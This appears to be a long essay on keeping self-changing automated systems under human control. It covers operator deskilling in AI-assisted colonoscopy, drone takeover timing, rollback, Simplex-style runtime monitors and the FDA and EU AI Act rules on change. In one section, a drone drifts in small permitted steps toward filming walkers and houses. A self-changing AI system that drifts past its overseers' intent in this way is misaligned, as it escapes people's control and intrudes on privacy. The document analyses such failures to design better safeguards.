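Bainbridge's operator loses a skill through lack of practice, and practice would restore it because the plant still responds to its valves as it always did. When a system changes its own function, a person can retain a skill fully and find that it no longer fits. For example, a wheelchair user who has learned to hold the joystick slightly to the right, because the chair pulls left, will veer right when the chair stops pulling.

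How much of an operator's skill goes out of date depends on what the system changed. A doctor who uses software to help find growths in the bowel needs to be able to find them unaided and to judge the software's suggestions. If the software retrains itself, the doctor has to learn to judge it again, but the unaided skill remains useful because bowels have not changed. A drone pilot may lose both skills. If a relearned flight controller changes how the drone responds to the stick, the pilot has to take over a drone whose handling they have never practised.

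Self-change can also hide the need to take over. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the failure is beyond control, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. That advice is hard to apply to a self-adaptive system, because people often buy one so that it keeps working when something goes wrong. A compromise is to let the system compensate but show how much it is compensating. A drone that needs 60 per cent of its roll control just to fly straight should display that figure, even while it is flying well.

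### Attention and over-reliance

Citing research on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention effectively on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

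People who receive advice from a machine may also stop looking for themselves. In a letter about AI in colonoscopy, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) use the term automation bias for cases in which clinicians defer to an AI suggestion even when it is wrong. In another letter to the same journal, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors with AI assistance moved their eyes less over the bowel wall and more often mistook normal tissue for growths. Levartovsky and Kopylov conclude that the doctors were waiting for the computer's marks instead of searching systematically. A more efficient search would not explain the extra mistakes, although it could explain the shorter eye movements.

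Over-reliance does more harm when the system changes, because retrained software can start to make mistakes in the cases a doctor has learned to leave to it, as with update B and the nest photographs.

### How long a takeover takes

People need time to understand a situation as well as time to reach the controls. According to Bainbridge, operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly lacks that understanding and can act only on minimal information. The 15 to 30 minutes applies to large, slow plants and would be far too long for most drones or cars. But the distracted drivers who had to take back control in the 2018 study of automatic steering faced the same problem on a shorter timescale.

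A rough calculation shows what an alarm has to achieve. It must come at a distance of at least

speed × (time to respond + time to understand + time for the correction to work).

Suppose the drone flies towards the power line at 5 metres a second and raises the alarm 60 metres from it, which leaves 12 seconds. The operator needs 4 seconds to pick up the controls and 10 to work out what is happening, and the drone needs 3 to turn away. Together these take 17 seconds, so the takeover fails. It would succeed if the alarm came at 85 metres, or if the drone slowed to 3 metres a second as it raised the alarm, which would leave 20 seconds.

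If the drone has relearned how it responds to the stick, and the operator needs 25 seconds to understand the change, the total rises to 32 seconds and neither remedy is enough. The alarm would have to come at 160 metres, or the drone would have to slow to under 1.9 metres a second.

Earlier alarms are more often needless, because a drone 160 metres from a power line will usually turn away by itself. Operators who receive many needless alarms will start to ignore them, and Bainbridge observed that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people more than it helps. Slowing down or hovering is often better, since it gives the operator more time without making the alarm less accurate. After a change that affects handling, designers also need to measure again how long operators take to understand the situation. Until somebody has flown the new version, they should program the drone to allow for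 a slow takeover.

### Loss of skill among colonoscopists

The best-known recent evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma, and a higher rate goes with better cancer prevention.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The doctors then did some colonoscopies with the software and some without it, assigned at random by examination date. In the three months before the software was introduced, they found an adenoma in 28.4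 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found an adenoma in 22.4 per cent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Lost skill is only one possible explanation for the fall in the detection rate. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, mainly because Poland suspended a screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that this extra workload, rather than the AI, could have caused the fall. Patients were also slightly younger in the second period (median age 59, down from 62), and younger people have fewer adenomas. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they grouped patients only as under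 60 or not.

Two other figures from the study make the result harder to interpret. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies, below the original 28.4 per cent, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A heavier workload or a change in patients would have lowered detection both with and without the software, but so would a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, at 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the work as a way of generating hypotheses and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

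A larger study has since found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. The researchers counted colonoscopies that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

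| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its starting rate. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, so the study cannot rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The software also did not measurably help the experienced doctors while it was on, and if they largely ignored it, they had little chance to become dependent on it.

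The studies also differ in timing. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided performance while the doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the software had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after removal. Someone who has to take over from a machine they were using minutes earlier has no time for that recovery, so the Polish study is more relevant to them.

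A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also measured unaided performance while doctors continued to use the software, and found no decline over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial about that study, calls the result reassuring but notes that the study took place at a single centre and that its team included developers of the software. Doctors may also improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. The editorial contrasts the result with a decline in Poland that it says occurred mainly among less experienced doctors, but all the Polish doctors were experienced.

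*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Loss of unaided skill in colonoscopy is plausible but so far unproven. The Polish and Norwegian results are relevant to whether people keep an old skill, but neither team tested software that changed itself, so the results don't show how quickly people can learn a new one.

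### Practising without the system

The usual remedy for fading skill is practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator if manual control would be absurd. For doctors, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI turned off. They argue that doctors who use a reliable tool shift their effort to other parts of the job, and that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is absent or misleading. They therefore reject the Polish result as a reason to retreat from AI.

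If the software works, doctors who practise without it on real patients will miss some adenomas they would otherwise have found. In the second period of the Polish study, the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found adenomas was 2.9 percentage points higher when the software was on. If we take that difference at face value, a hospital that turned the software off for 100 of every 1,000 patients would find adenomas in about three fewer people. Practising on a simulator avoids this harm but may be less realistic.

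Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately, which is sensible but needs a lot of data. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a fall in one doctor's detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, an auditor would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the change and 820 after it. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each in the first three months, so one doctor would take almost five years to do 820. Pooling all 19 doctors would cut this to about three months, but would hide which of them had lost skill. If the software retrained itself every month, even the pooled audit of performance with AI would mix results from three versions of the software.

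Practice without the system is also only part of what a person needs. It suits the colonoscopist, whose unaided task stays the same. But if an update changes how a drone handles, a pilot who trained on the old version could have learned habits that are now dangerous. Designers could help by holding non-urgent handling changes and releasing them together just before a practice session.

### What the controllability specification requires

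*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, gives two conditions for controllability. The system must be able to present its state well enough for a controller to control it, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The operator at the reed bed, for example, should be able to see the drone's height and battery charge and to make it land.

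The first condition is hard to meet when a system learns. A relearned flight controller may consist of thousands of numbers, and a pilot would learn nothing from seeing them all on a screen. ISO/IEC accepts that designers cannot fully determine a deep-learning model's possible outputs in advance, so the model may have states that nobody has identified. ISO/IEC also classes uncertain states as unsafe. Read strictly, this means that a drone that has just relearned to fly is unsafe until somebody has checked it, however well it seems to fly, which is inconvenient but probably right.

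The specification treats a transfer of control as a handover of the switches and functions that someone can use to control the system. Ideally, this happens within reasonable limits of time, energy and complexity. What counts as a reasonable time has to be determined from the particular case. At the power line, for example, it was 17 seconds, then 32 when the drone changed.

A system can meet both conditions and still leave people unable to take over. ISO/IEC defines a controller as an authorised human or another external agent, and deliberately leaves open which of them is in charge. A managing system that supervises a drone could arguably count as a controller. The specification rightly calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, since controls have to exist before anyone can use them. But only a test with a particular person would show whether that person can use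 them.

### Rolling back a damaged drone

Rollback seems to be the simplest protection against a bad self-change because it returns the system to a version that people know. ISO/IEC similarly describes how a system that fails to reach an intended state can return to its original state, for example through a reset, and then try again or stay there. But some changes to the machine itself are irreversible, as are some changes to its surroundings, which the specification warns about.

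A fixed-wing drone, which cannot stop and hover, clips a branch and loses the tip of its left wing. That wing now produces less lift, so the drone keeps rolling to the left. Within seconds, its flight controller relearns how to fly level by holding the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll the aircraft, at 60 per cent of their full movement to the right. A minute later, the pilot sees a notice that the controller has changed itself and reasonably presses the rollback button.

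Rollback restores the earlier controller while the wing is still broken. Engineers tested that controller for hundreds of hours, but on an undamaged aircraft. Suppose it moves the ailerons in proportion to how far the drone has banked, reaching full movement at 60 degrees. Level flight now needs 60 per cent of full movement, which the controller applies only when the drone is banked 0.6 × 60 = 36 degrees to the left, so it cannot hold the drone level. The drone goes into a steep left turn, in which less of the wings' lift acts upwards, and it sinks. Many real controllers would correct a steady error like this one, but worse damage could make them fail too.

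Handing the pilot direct control of the ailerons could be just as bad. The drone rolls left when the stick is centred, so the pilot has to hold it 60 per cent of the way to the right to fly straight, which leaves only 40 per cent for turning right. A pilot who had practised this might manage, but one who had flown only undamaged drones would have a few seconds to work this out.

A better option is to freeze the new controller, so that it stops learning but keeps balancing the aircraft while the pilot chooses the heading, height and landing place. This gives the pilot the authority that matters most here without requiring a skill they were never taught. Freezing works only if the new controller is sound. If a faulty sensor reported a roll that was not happening, the controller may have learned to compensate for a broken wing when the wing is intact, and rollback would be the right choice.

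| Fallback | Wing broken, new controller sound | Wing intact, new controller wrong | Wing broken, new controller wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the earlier controller | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Give the pilot the ailerons | Needs special practice | Works if the pilot is in practice | Needs special practice |
| Freeze the new controller | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Release a parachute | Works with enough height and clear ground below | Same | Same |

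The pilot has to know which column applies and cannot rely on the controller for this, because the controller may be mistaken. They need separate evidence about the wing, such as footage from a camera pointed at it or readings from a strain sensor. For this drone, an observable state must include the aircraft's condition as well as the software version.

### What to store, test and rehearse

A usable fallback has to work on the drone in its current condition, from its current position, in the time that remains, and without relying on the part that failed. An archive of old versions does not guarantee any of this. Engineers should store each version with a description of the aircraft they tested it on, so that the drone can warn the pilot when its condition no longer matches that description. After damage such as a broken wing, the drone should also save a copy of the new controller once it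 has flown steadily for a while. If the controller keeps learning and gets worse, the pilot can then return to a version that fits the damaged drone.

Storing a more tolerant controller as well would help. In the Bristol group's wind-tunnel tests, the controller trained on many randomly varied aircraft kept flying well when the researchers altered the real aircraft. Such a controller may fly less efficiently than one tuned to a particular aircraft, but a fallback only has to land safely. The alterations in those tests were milder than a missing wing tip, so engineers would need to test the controller on the kinds of damage they expect.

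Testing has to include the switch between controllers, starting from bad positions. A fallback that works well in level flight may lose 40 metres of height if it begins in a steep bank, so it could not recover from that bank at 30 metres. Engineers should also check what the two controllers share, because switching doesn't help if both depend on the same faulty sensor.

Rehearsal is harder because no one can simulate an unforeseen fault. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies and using simulators to expose trainees to rare events that only the trainer knows about. For this drone, an instructor could break the simulated wing in some trials and the sensor in others, let the controller relearn, and then ask the pilot to take over without saying which had failed. The pilots' takeover times would show how early the alarm has to come.

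If pilots cannot choose correctly in the time available, the drone will have to select a response automatically. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response was necessary whatever it cost. She concluded that a process should not be built if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. People can still exercise control beforehand by deciding which fallback the drone will use and where it may fly. A parachute may be good enough over the reed bed, but the operator may have to decide not to fly over the village, where the falling drone could land on somebody.

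## Limits on self-change that are enforced during operation

When a drone can fail faster than its pilot can react, the pilot can influence the outcome only by deciding beforehand what should happen. People can handle self-change in the same way, by deciding in advance what the system may alter and having a separate mechanism enforce that decision. The permitted range of change is the set of changes a system may make to itself without new approval. At the reed bed, it might include changes to the drone's height, route and flight controller but not to its choice of camera. This resembles the change plans that some regulators approve in advance, except that here software enforces the limits while the system runs. The mechanism has to be separate because otherwise the drone could rewrite its own limits.

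The simplest way to limit a system's changes is to give it a list of permitted options. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) describes a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, whose learned software switches between controllers in flight but can choose only from a library that engineers have certified beforehand. In the mathematical model, every controller in the library keeps the drone inside the same set of safe states, so no sequence of switches can take it outside. The demonstration covers only hovering, and a list cannot include a manoeuvre that the drone has yet to learn.

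### A monitor and a fallback

The Simplex architecture allows unlisted behaviour by checking what a controller does instead of certifying the controller. It has three parts: an advanced controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple fallback controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers and update control software on running systems, so it suits self-change.

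Suppose the reed-bed drone must not cross the village boundary. Its learned controller flies the survey, and its fallback simply brakes at 2 metres per second squared until the drone hovers. The monitor measures the drone's distance from the boundary and its speed towards it. Every half second, the monitor goes through three steps.

1. It takes the learned controller's next command and predicts the drone's position and speed half a second later.
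2. It calculates whether the fallback could still stop the drone short of the boundary from there.
3. If so, it passes the command on. If not, it discards the command and puts the fallback in charge.

At a speed of v metres a second, the fallback needs v²/(2 × 2) metres to stop the drone, and the designers add 3 metres for errors in measuring position. The drone therefore needs 16 + 3 = 19 metres at 8 metres a second and 4 + 3 = 7 metres at 4 metres a second. If the next command would leave the drone 18 metres from the boundary at 8 metres a second, the fallback takes over.

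*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states in which a system obeys a limit now from states in which it can continue to obey it. A drone 5 metres from the boundary and flying towards it at 8 metres a second has not crossed it, but the fallback can no longer prevent it from crossing. A monitor that waited for the drone to reach the boundary would always act too late.

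The monitor's calculation depends only on the boundary and the fallback, not on how the learned controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore do not have to repeat the safety proof when the main controller changes. The drone could relearn how to fly every night and the guarantee about the boundary would still hold. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, since the learned controller proposes actions but can control the machine only while certain conditions hold.

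Designers also have to decide what happens after the fallback takes over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the fallback stays in control for good in the traditional design. Their version retrains the learned controller during operation and can hand control back to it. Control can return automatically or only after an operator has investigated the problem and approved the return. Requiring approval gives the operator real authority over a controller that has just misbehaved. But if gusts of wind trigger ten switches a day, the operator will probably start approving returns without investigating, so it may be better to require approval only when the controller is new or the switches keep recurring.

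### What the monitor assumes

The guarantee at the boundary holds only if the monitor's map is right, its position estimate is accurate to within 3 metres and the drone can brake as hard as expected. If a strong tailwind halves the braking, a drone at 8 metres a second needs 32 metres to stop instead of 16, and it could overrun the boundary by up to 16 metres. Damage to the drone could also cause an overrun. The 3-metre margin may come from test flights, and Zheng and colleagues warn that a threshold estimated from testing is evidence, not a formal guarantee.

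Designers can at least avoid trusting the fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that checks the fallback's plans during operation instead of requiring proof in advance that the fallback is safe. If the fallback fails to produce a new safe plan, the system can follow the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. The method still needs an accurate prediction of how the aircraft will move.

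Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. A system that deals with the more critical danger first may save the aircraft by leaving that area. Most people would agree with that choice, but few conflicts are so clear. Somebody has to decide beforehand, for example, whether an aircraft should fly over the gardens if that is the only way to avoid a flock of geese.

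### Small steps to an unwanted function

A monitor can enforce every limit perfectly and still let the system become something its owner never wanted. Suppose the reed-bed drone may change itself after each flight, subject to three limits. Let h be its height, p its distance from the nearest person, and qₙ the share of camera time it spends on a footpath beside the reeds after n changes. The permitted range is

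h ≤ 120 metres,

p ≥ 30 metres,

|qₙ₊₁ − qₙ| ≤ 0.05.

The first two limits restrict behaviour, and the last restricts how fast the drone can change. At the start, the drone ignores the footpath, so q₀ = 0. It then learns that walkers disturb the birds, and that it startles fewer birds if it knows where the walkers are and times its passes around them. At 100 metres, it needs 40 per cent of its camera time to cover the reeds, which leaves 60 per cent spare.

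| Changes so far | Camera time on the footpath | Latest change permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Yes |
| 4 | 20% | Yes |
| 8 | 40% | Yes |
| 12 | 60% | Yes |

After 12 changes, the drone spends more time filming people than reeds. It has never flown too high or too close to anyone, and no single change exceeded 5 percentage points. In general, n changes of at most r each can add up to n × r, so a limit on the rate of change only delays the drift.

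As with notices of change, the monitor can measure from the last version that a person approved, for example by requiring |qₙ − q₀| ≤ 0.10. It would then refuse the third change. But if the operator approves the current version every month, the drone can still gain 10 points a month and reach 60 per cent in half a year. The operator should therefore see the current version compared with the original as well as with last month's.

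Even a limit on total change only restricts drift in a quantity that somebody chose to measure. Suppose the thermal camera is already in use, and the drone starts flying at dusk and keeping its pictures for a month. Neither change seems important for a bird survey, but together they create a record of which houses by the lake are empty in the evenings. A limit on each setting would not prevent this. The range could instead expire after a fixed number of changes, so that a person has to review what the drone can now do as a whole. These reviews would take up some of the time that the limits were supposed to save.

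### Testing a swarm before release

More testing before release cannot replace limits during operation, because tests of a learning system go out of date when it changes, and for dangerous tasks the evidence is hard to gather. TAS Functionality Node's *Regulation* notes that regulators can judge a box-stacking robot from its service record by counting dropped boxes, but cannot do the same with a surgical robot's mishaps.

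Robot swarms are hard to test even if no robot changes its program, because the behaviour that matters is that of the whole group. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) sets out a process for assuring the safety of this emergent behaviour, adapted from guidance on machine learning. According to the paper, existing robot standards cover individual robots but not the behaviour of a swarm.

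AERoS has six stages. Developers define what the assurance must cover, set safety requirements for the whole swarm, decide what data and test environments they need, design the robots' individual behaviour, verify the resulting group behaviour, and then test it on the real system. Each stage adds evidence to a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. If a problem emerges, developers return to an earlier stage.

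The example is the cloakroom swarm, which works at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. The person deploying it can choose the number of robots and their maximum speed. The swarm's requirements include the following:

| Concern | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Guests | Robots travel below 0.25 metres a second within 3 metres of a guest |
| Trained staff | Robots travel below 0.5 metres a second within 2 metres of staff |
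| Blockages | Fewer than 10% of robots stand still outside the delivery area at any time |
| Supervision | A trained person monitors 5 to 20 robots at a time |

Such numbers make the limits testable, but their effect depends on the swarm's size. With five robots, "fewer than 10 per cent" means that none may stand still. With 50, four may, and four robots 25 centimetres wide would fill a 1-metre doorway. People must also carry devices that send their location to the robots. This was the only safety requirement that Abeywickrama and colleagues did not validate in simulation, yet the speed limit near guests may depend on it. If it does, a guest who handed over a coat with the device in the pocket would lose that protection.

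In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) then tested a small version of the cloakroom, with five robots in an arena 3.7 metres square. One rule barred robots from the area in front of the fire exit. They ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, 10 in a detailed one and 5 with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. The robots broke the rule in all three settings. On average, a robot was in the forbidden area for 46 seconds per trial in the detailed simulation and 73 seconds in reality. More than one robot was in the surrounding buffer zone for an average of 11 seconds in the detailed simulation and 44 in reality.

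The simulation showed the problem but underestimated its size. Five real trials are too few to say by how much, and the cameras that tracked the robots lost between 10 and 21 per cent of the position data. The robots also moved largely at random, with nothing to steer them away from the exit. The researchers suggest placing a Bluetooth beacon there and designing the robots to avoid it, so that each robot would enforce the requirement as it moves. The rule that at most one robot may be in the buffer zone is harder to enforce, because two robots could each find it empty and enter together. The robots would have to coordinate, or something outside the swarm would have to monitor them all.

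AERoS is mainly a way of building and checking a robot swarm before people use it. It does not cover robots that learn, and the whole process had not yet been worked through on a single example.

### Certification that continues

In their roadmap, Abeywickrama and colleagues call for continuous certification, which would make approval depend on evidence that the system keeps collecting after release. One way to do this is to update the safety case. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes earlier work that uses counts of events during operation to update the probabilities in the case, which reveals drift. In another approach, engineers list the challenges that could defeat each safety claim, and monitors look for evidence of them.

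Suppose the drone's certificate requires that the fallback take over in no more than 2 per cent of flights. In 100 test flights before release, it took over once. After the drone changes its own controller, the fallback takes over in 3 of the next 20 flights. Pooling all the flights gives 4 in 120, or 3.3 per cent, so the certificate lapses and the drone has to stop using the new controller. If the change made the old flights irrelevant, the rate is 3 in 20, or 15 per cent, and the problem is much more urgent. As with the drone's 3,000 failure-free hours, somebody has to decide how much of the old record still counts.

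Continuous certification would keep approval up to date, but it could also leave people out of the approval process. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes that the safety argument should evolve together with the system. If software changes the system, updates the argument and renews the certificate, the certificate will always be current even though no person has approved the current system. A reasonable compromise would be to let software renew the certificate while the total change since the last human signature is small, and to require a new signature once that total becomes large.

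### Systems that keep learning

Some recent work tries to keep a system within its limits while it learns. Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, flew a small drone through a canyon in their laboratory that narrowed along the route. Air from the rotors bounced off the walls and pushed the drone around. Before each action, the system calculated every position the drone could reach over the next few steps. If the drone might hit a wall or be unable to recover, a backup controller supplied the action instead and the learner skipped that training step.

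Such calculations usually assume the worst possible disturbance, which leaves the drone little room to explore. Hadjiloizou and colleagues instead estimated the disturbance from recent flight data, using the average plus or minus three standard deviations. They report that the drone could explore more freely without becoming less safe. But disturbances can still exceed these bounds. If they follow a normal distribution, about 1 in 370 will do so, or one every 37 seconds on average for a drone that checks ten times a second, though most would do no harm. The method also assumes well-behaved disturbances such as gusts, and does not cover a person suddenly pushing the drone.

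Results are worse when the learner has to keep to the limits without outside enforcement. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez et al., 2026) tested this with simulated robots. One robot had to run below a speed limit while losing and regaining legs, and a robotic arm had to do everyday tasks without tipping over a coffee mug. Robots trained with existing methods generally could not both stay within the limits and retain their ability to handle earlier conditions. The paper's new methods helped only partly.

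The test was lenient in two ways. The software was notified when conditions changed, and it had to respect the limits only on average, whereas the villagers may find even one flight over the gardens unacceptable. These results support using a separate monitor, because designers cannot yet rely on a learning system to retain its own limits. They do not show that every useful limit can be monitored.

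### Safety or agency?

It is fairly clear that enforced limits can make a self-changing system safer. Whether they also preserve agency depends largely on who chose them.

The argument that limits preserve human agency is that people exercise agency when they set them. A homeowner who gives a house-sitter keys to only some rooms has made a real decision, even if they never check on the house. Limits also let people make statements about a self-changing system that stay true longer than most other statements about it. The operator at the reed bed may have no idea how the drone will fly next month, but can still tell the villagers that it will not cross the boundary.

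However, a limit rules out some behaviour and leaves the rest to the system, so a wheelchair could obey a rule against collisions by never leaving the bedroom. In their roadmap, Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a driverless car in a crowded market square. The safest choice is to wait until the way is completely clear, but the car may get further by creeping forward. If an engineer fixes the level of caution at the factory and passengers cannot change it, the limit expresses only the engineer's agency, because the engineer has decided how long every passenger will wait.

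Auto GCAS, a system that stops F-16 fighters from hitting the ground, shows that strict enforcement can leave users with choices. It works like Simplex, with a human pilot as the main controller. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn and his aircraft dived more than 9,000 feet in under 10 seconds, until the system rolled it level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots can turn the system off, interrupt a manoeuvre or choose smaller safety margins for low flying. Its designers ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions, and this ranking was critical to its acceptance. They also aimed for it to act only after an alert pilot would have acted.

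The drawback of these choices is that a pilot who turns the system off loses its protection. One pilot predicted that a single false activation would probably make pilots turn it off. Still, the comparison suggests that fixed limits alone mainly preserve safety. They also preserve agency for people who helped choose them, or who can see and change them.

### Who may revise the limits

Operators should probably have more freedom to tighten a limit than to loosen it. An operator who wants to keep the drone further from the village should usually be able to do so at once, because the worst result is normally a poorer survey. Loosening a limit mid-flight is riskier, since the operator may be annoyed by an interruption and not thinking about why the limit exists. That change could wait until after landing. The operator should never be allowed to loosen limits that law or ethics requires on the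 villagers' behalf.

A system may sometimes loosen a limit on itself. The canyon drone's software did this when it replaced the assumed worst disturbance with an estimate from flight data, which made the safety check less restrictive. That seems acceptable because people had fixed the aim of not hitting the walls, and the software only improved an estimate. If the reed-bed drone decided that startling 10 per cent of the birds was acceptable, it would be changing the aim people had set. A useful rule would let software revise its estimates of the world within bounds that people set, but only let a person change the aims.

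### Limits that nobody wrote down

Enforcing these limits assumes that people can specify them. Zheng and colleagues call this difficulty a "specification bottleneck", because requirements such as keeping a safe distance mean little until someone spells out the circumstances. The roadmap's example is a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. A program that tried to design its controller reported that this was impossible, because the specification did not say that walls stay still, so a wall could run into the robot. Adding that assumption solved the problem. But if the warehouse later installs sliding partitions, the proof that the robot will never hit a wall will no longer apply, even though the robot's written rule has not changed.

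A missing limit, such as the privacy rule that the reed-bed drone never had, is harder to notice than a missing assumption. Even a complete list of limits might not help because, as Zheng and colleagues note, some properties depend on hidden facts or future events that a monitor cannot observe. A drone can measure its height 100 times a second, but no sensor can detect whether a villager minds being filmed. Enforced limits therefore tend to cover what is easy to measure, which leaves out much of what people care about.

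Designers can reduce the damage from missing prohibitions by listing what the drone may do and requiring approval for everything else. If the list allows the camera to point only at the reeds, the drone cannot start filming a footpath or a garden without approval, even if nobody thought to forbid either. If the list leaves out something the drone needs to do, the operator receives a request. The drone will find fewer new solutions, and its operator will have to answer more requests, so this default suits decisions about cameras and people's homes better than decisions about propeller angle.

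## What the law requires when a system changes in use

Operators can limit what a drone may change about itself, but product safety law applies before they receive the drone. The law generally requires someone to assess a product before it goes on sale, and the resulting approval covers the product as assessed. If the product later changes its own functions, it may be unclear whether the approval covers the new version.

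According to the University of Bristol's *Regulatory requirements for evolving functionality in autonomous systems*, which describes a project that ended in 2024, existing regulation rests on "quasi-static design principles". These assume that a technology learns slowly enough for people to fully understand what it can do and intervene if necessary. If regulators required a new assessment after every change, a system that learned every night would be awaiting approval most of the time. American and European rules instead let manufacturers describe some changes in advance, so that one assessment covers them all, and require a new assessment for at least some other changes.

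### Plans for change in American medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices in the United States. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before changing a device significantly. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer avoid reapplying, as McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The plan has three parts, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The example in the table is invented.

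| Part of the plan | Example for software that marks growths in the bowel |
|---|---|
| The planned changes | Retrain the software every three months on new images |
| The method for developing, validating and introducing them | Test each version on 500 new colonoscopies, and release it only if it finds at least 92% of growths |
| An assessment of their impact | More marks on the screen may lead doctors to remove more harmless tissue |

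The FDA reviews the plan as part of the original application. The manufacturer can then make any change in the plan without applying again, but some modifications still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Retraining the bowel software on new images of the same kind would follow the plan, but teaching it to examine the stomach would not, because the plan doesn't mention the stomach.

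A plan like this suits a device that learns in batches. A hospital that performs 20 colonoscopies a day needs 25 working days to collect 500 new cases, which fits a three-month cycle. Software that changed after every patient could not pass the same test before each change. Its manufacturer would have to persuade the FDA that a much quicker automatic check was good enough, or that the learning process was safe whatever the software learned.

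The plan also relies heavily on the test. Suppose the test wrongly passes 5 per cent of inadequate versions. If the manufacturer produces 20 such versions over five years, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one reaches patients is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. This is a pessimistic case, because most manufacturers would surely produce some good versions in that time. But a plan approved by the FDA is a procedure that the manufacturer will use many times, so the FDA should consider the chance of an error across all the updates as well as in a single one.

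### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest product requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as many medical devices and programs that screen job applicants. A company that supplies such a system, which the Act calls a provider, must put it through a conformity assessment to show that it meets the requirements. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains what happens if the system changes afterwards. Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it and it does either of two things:

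- it affects whether the system meets the high-risk requirements;
- it modifies the intended purpose for which someone assessed the system.

A substantially modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. This applies even if the system stays with its current user, according to the wording in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*. The new assessment may take less work than it sounds, because manufacturers can reuse tests of anything the modification did not affect, under the EU's general guide to product rules.

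Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, one of the Act's explanatory passages, describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That description fits a system that learns a better way to do its job, but not clearly one that learns a different job.

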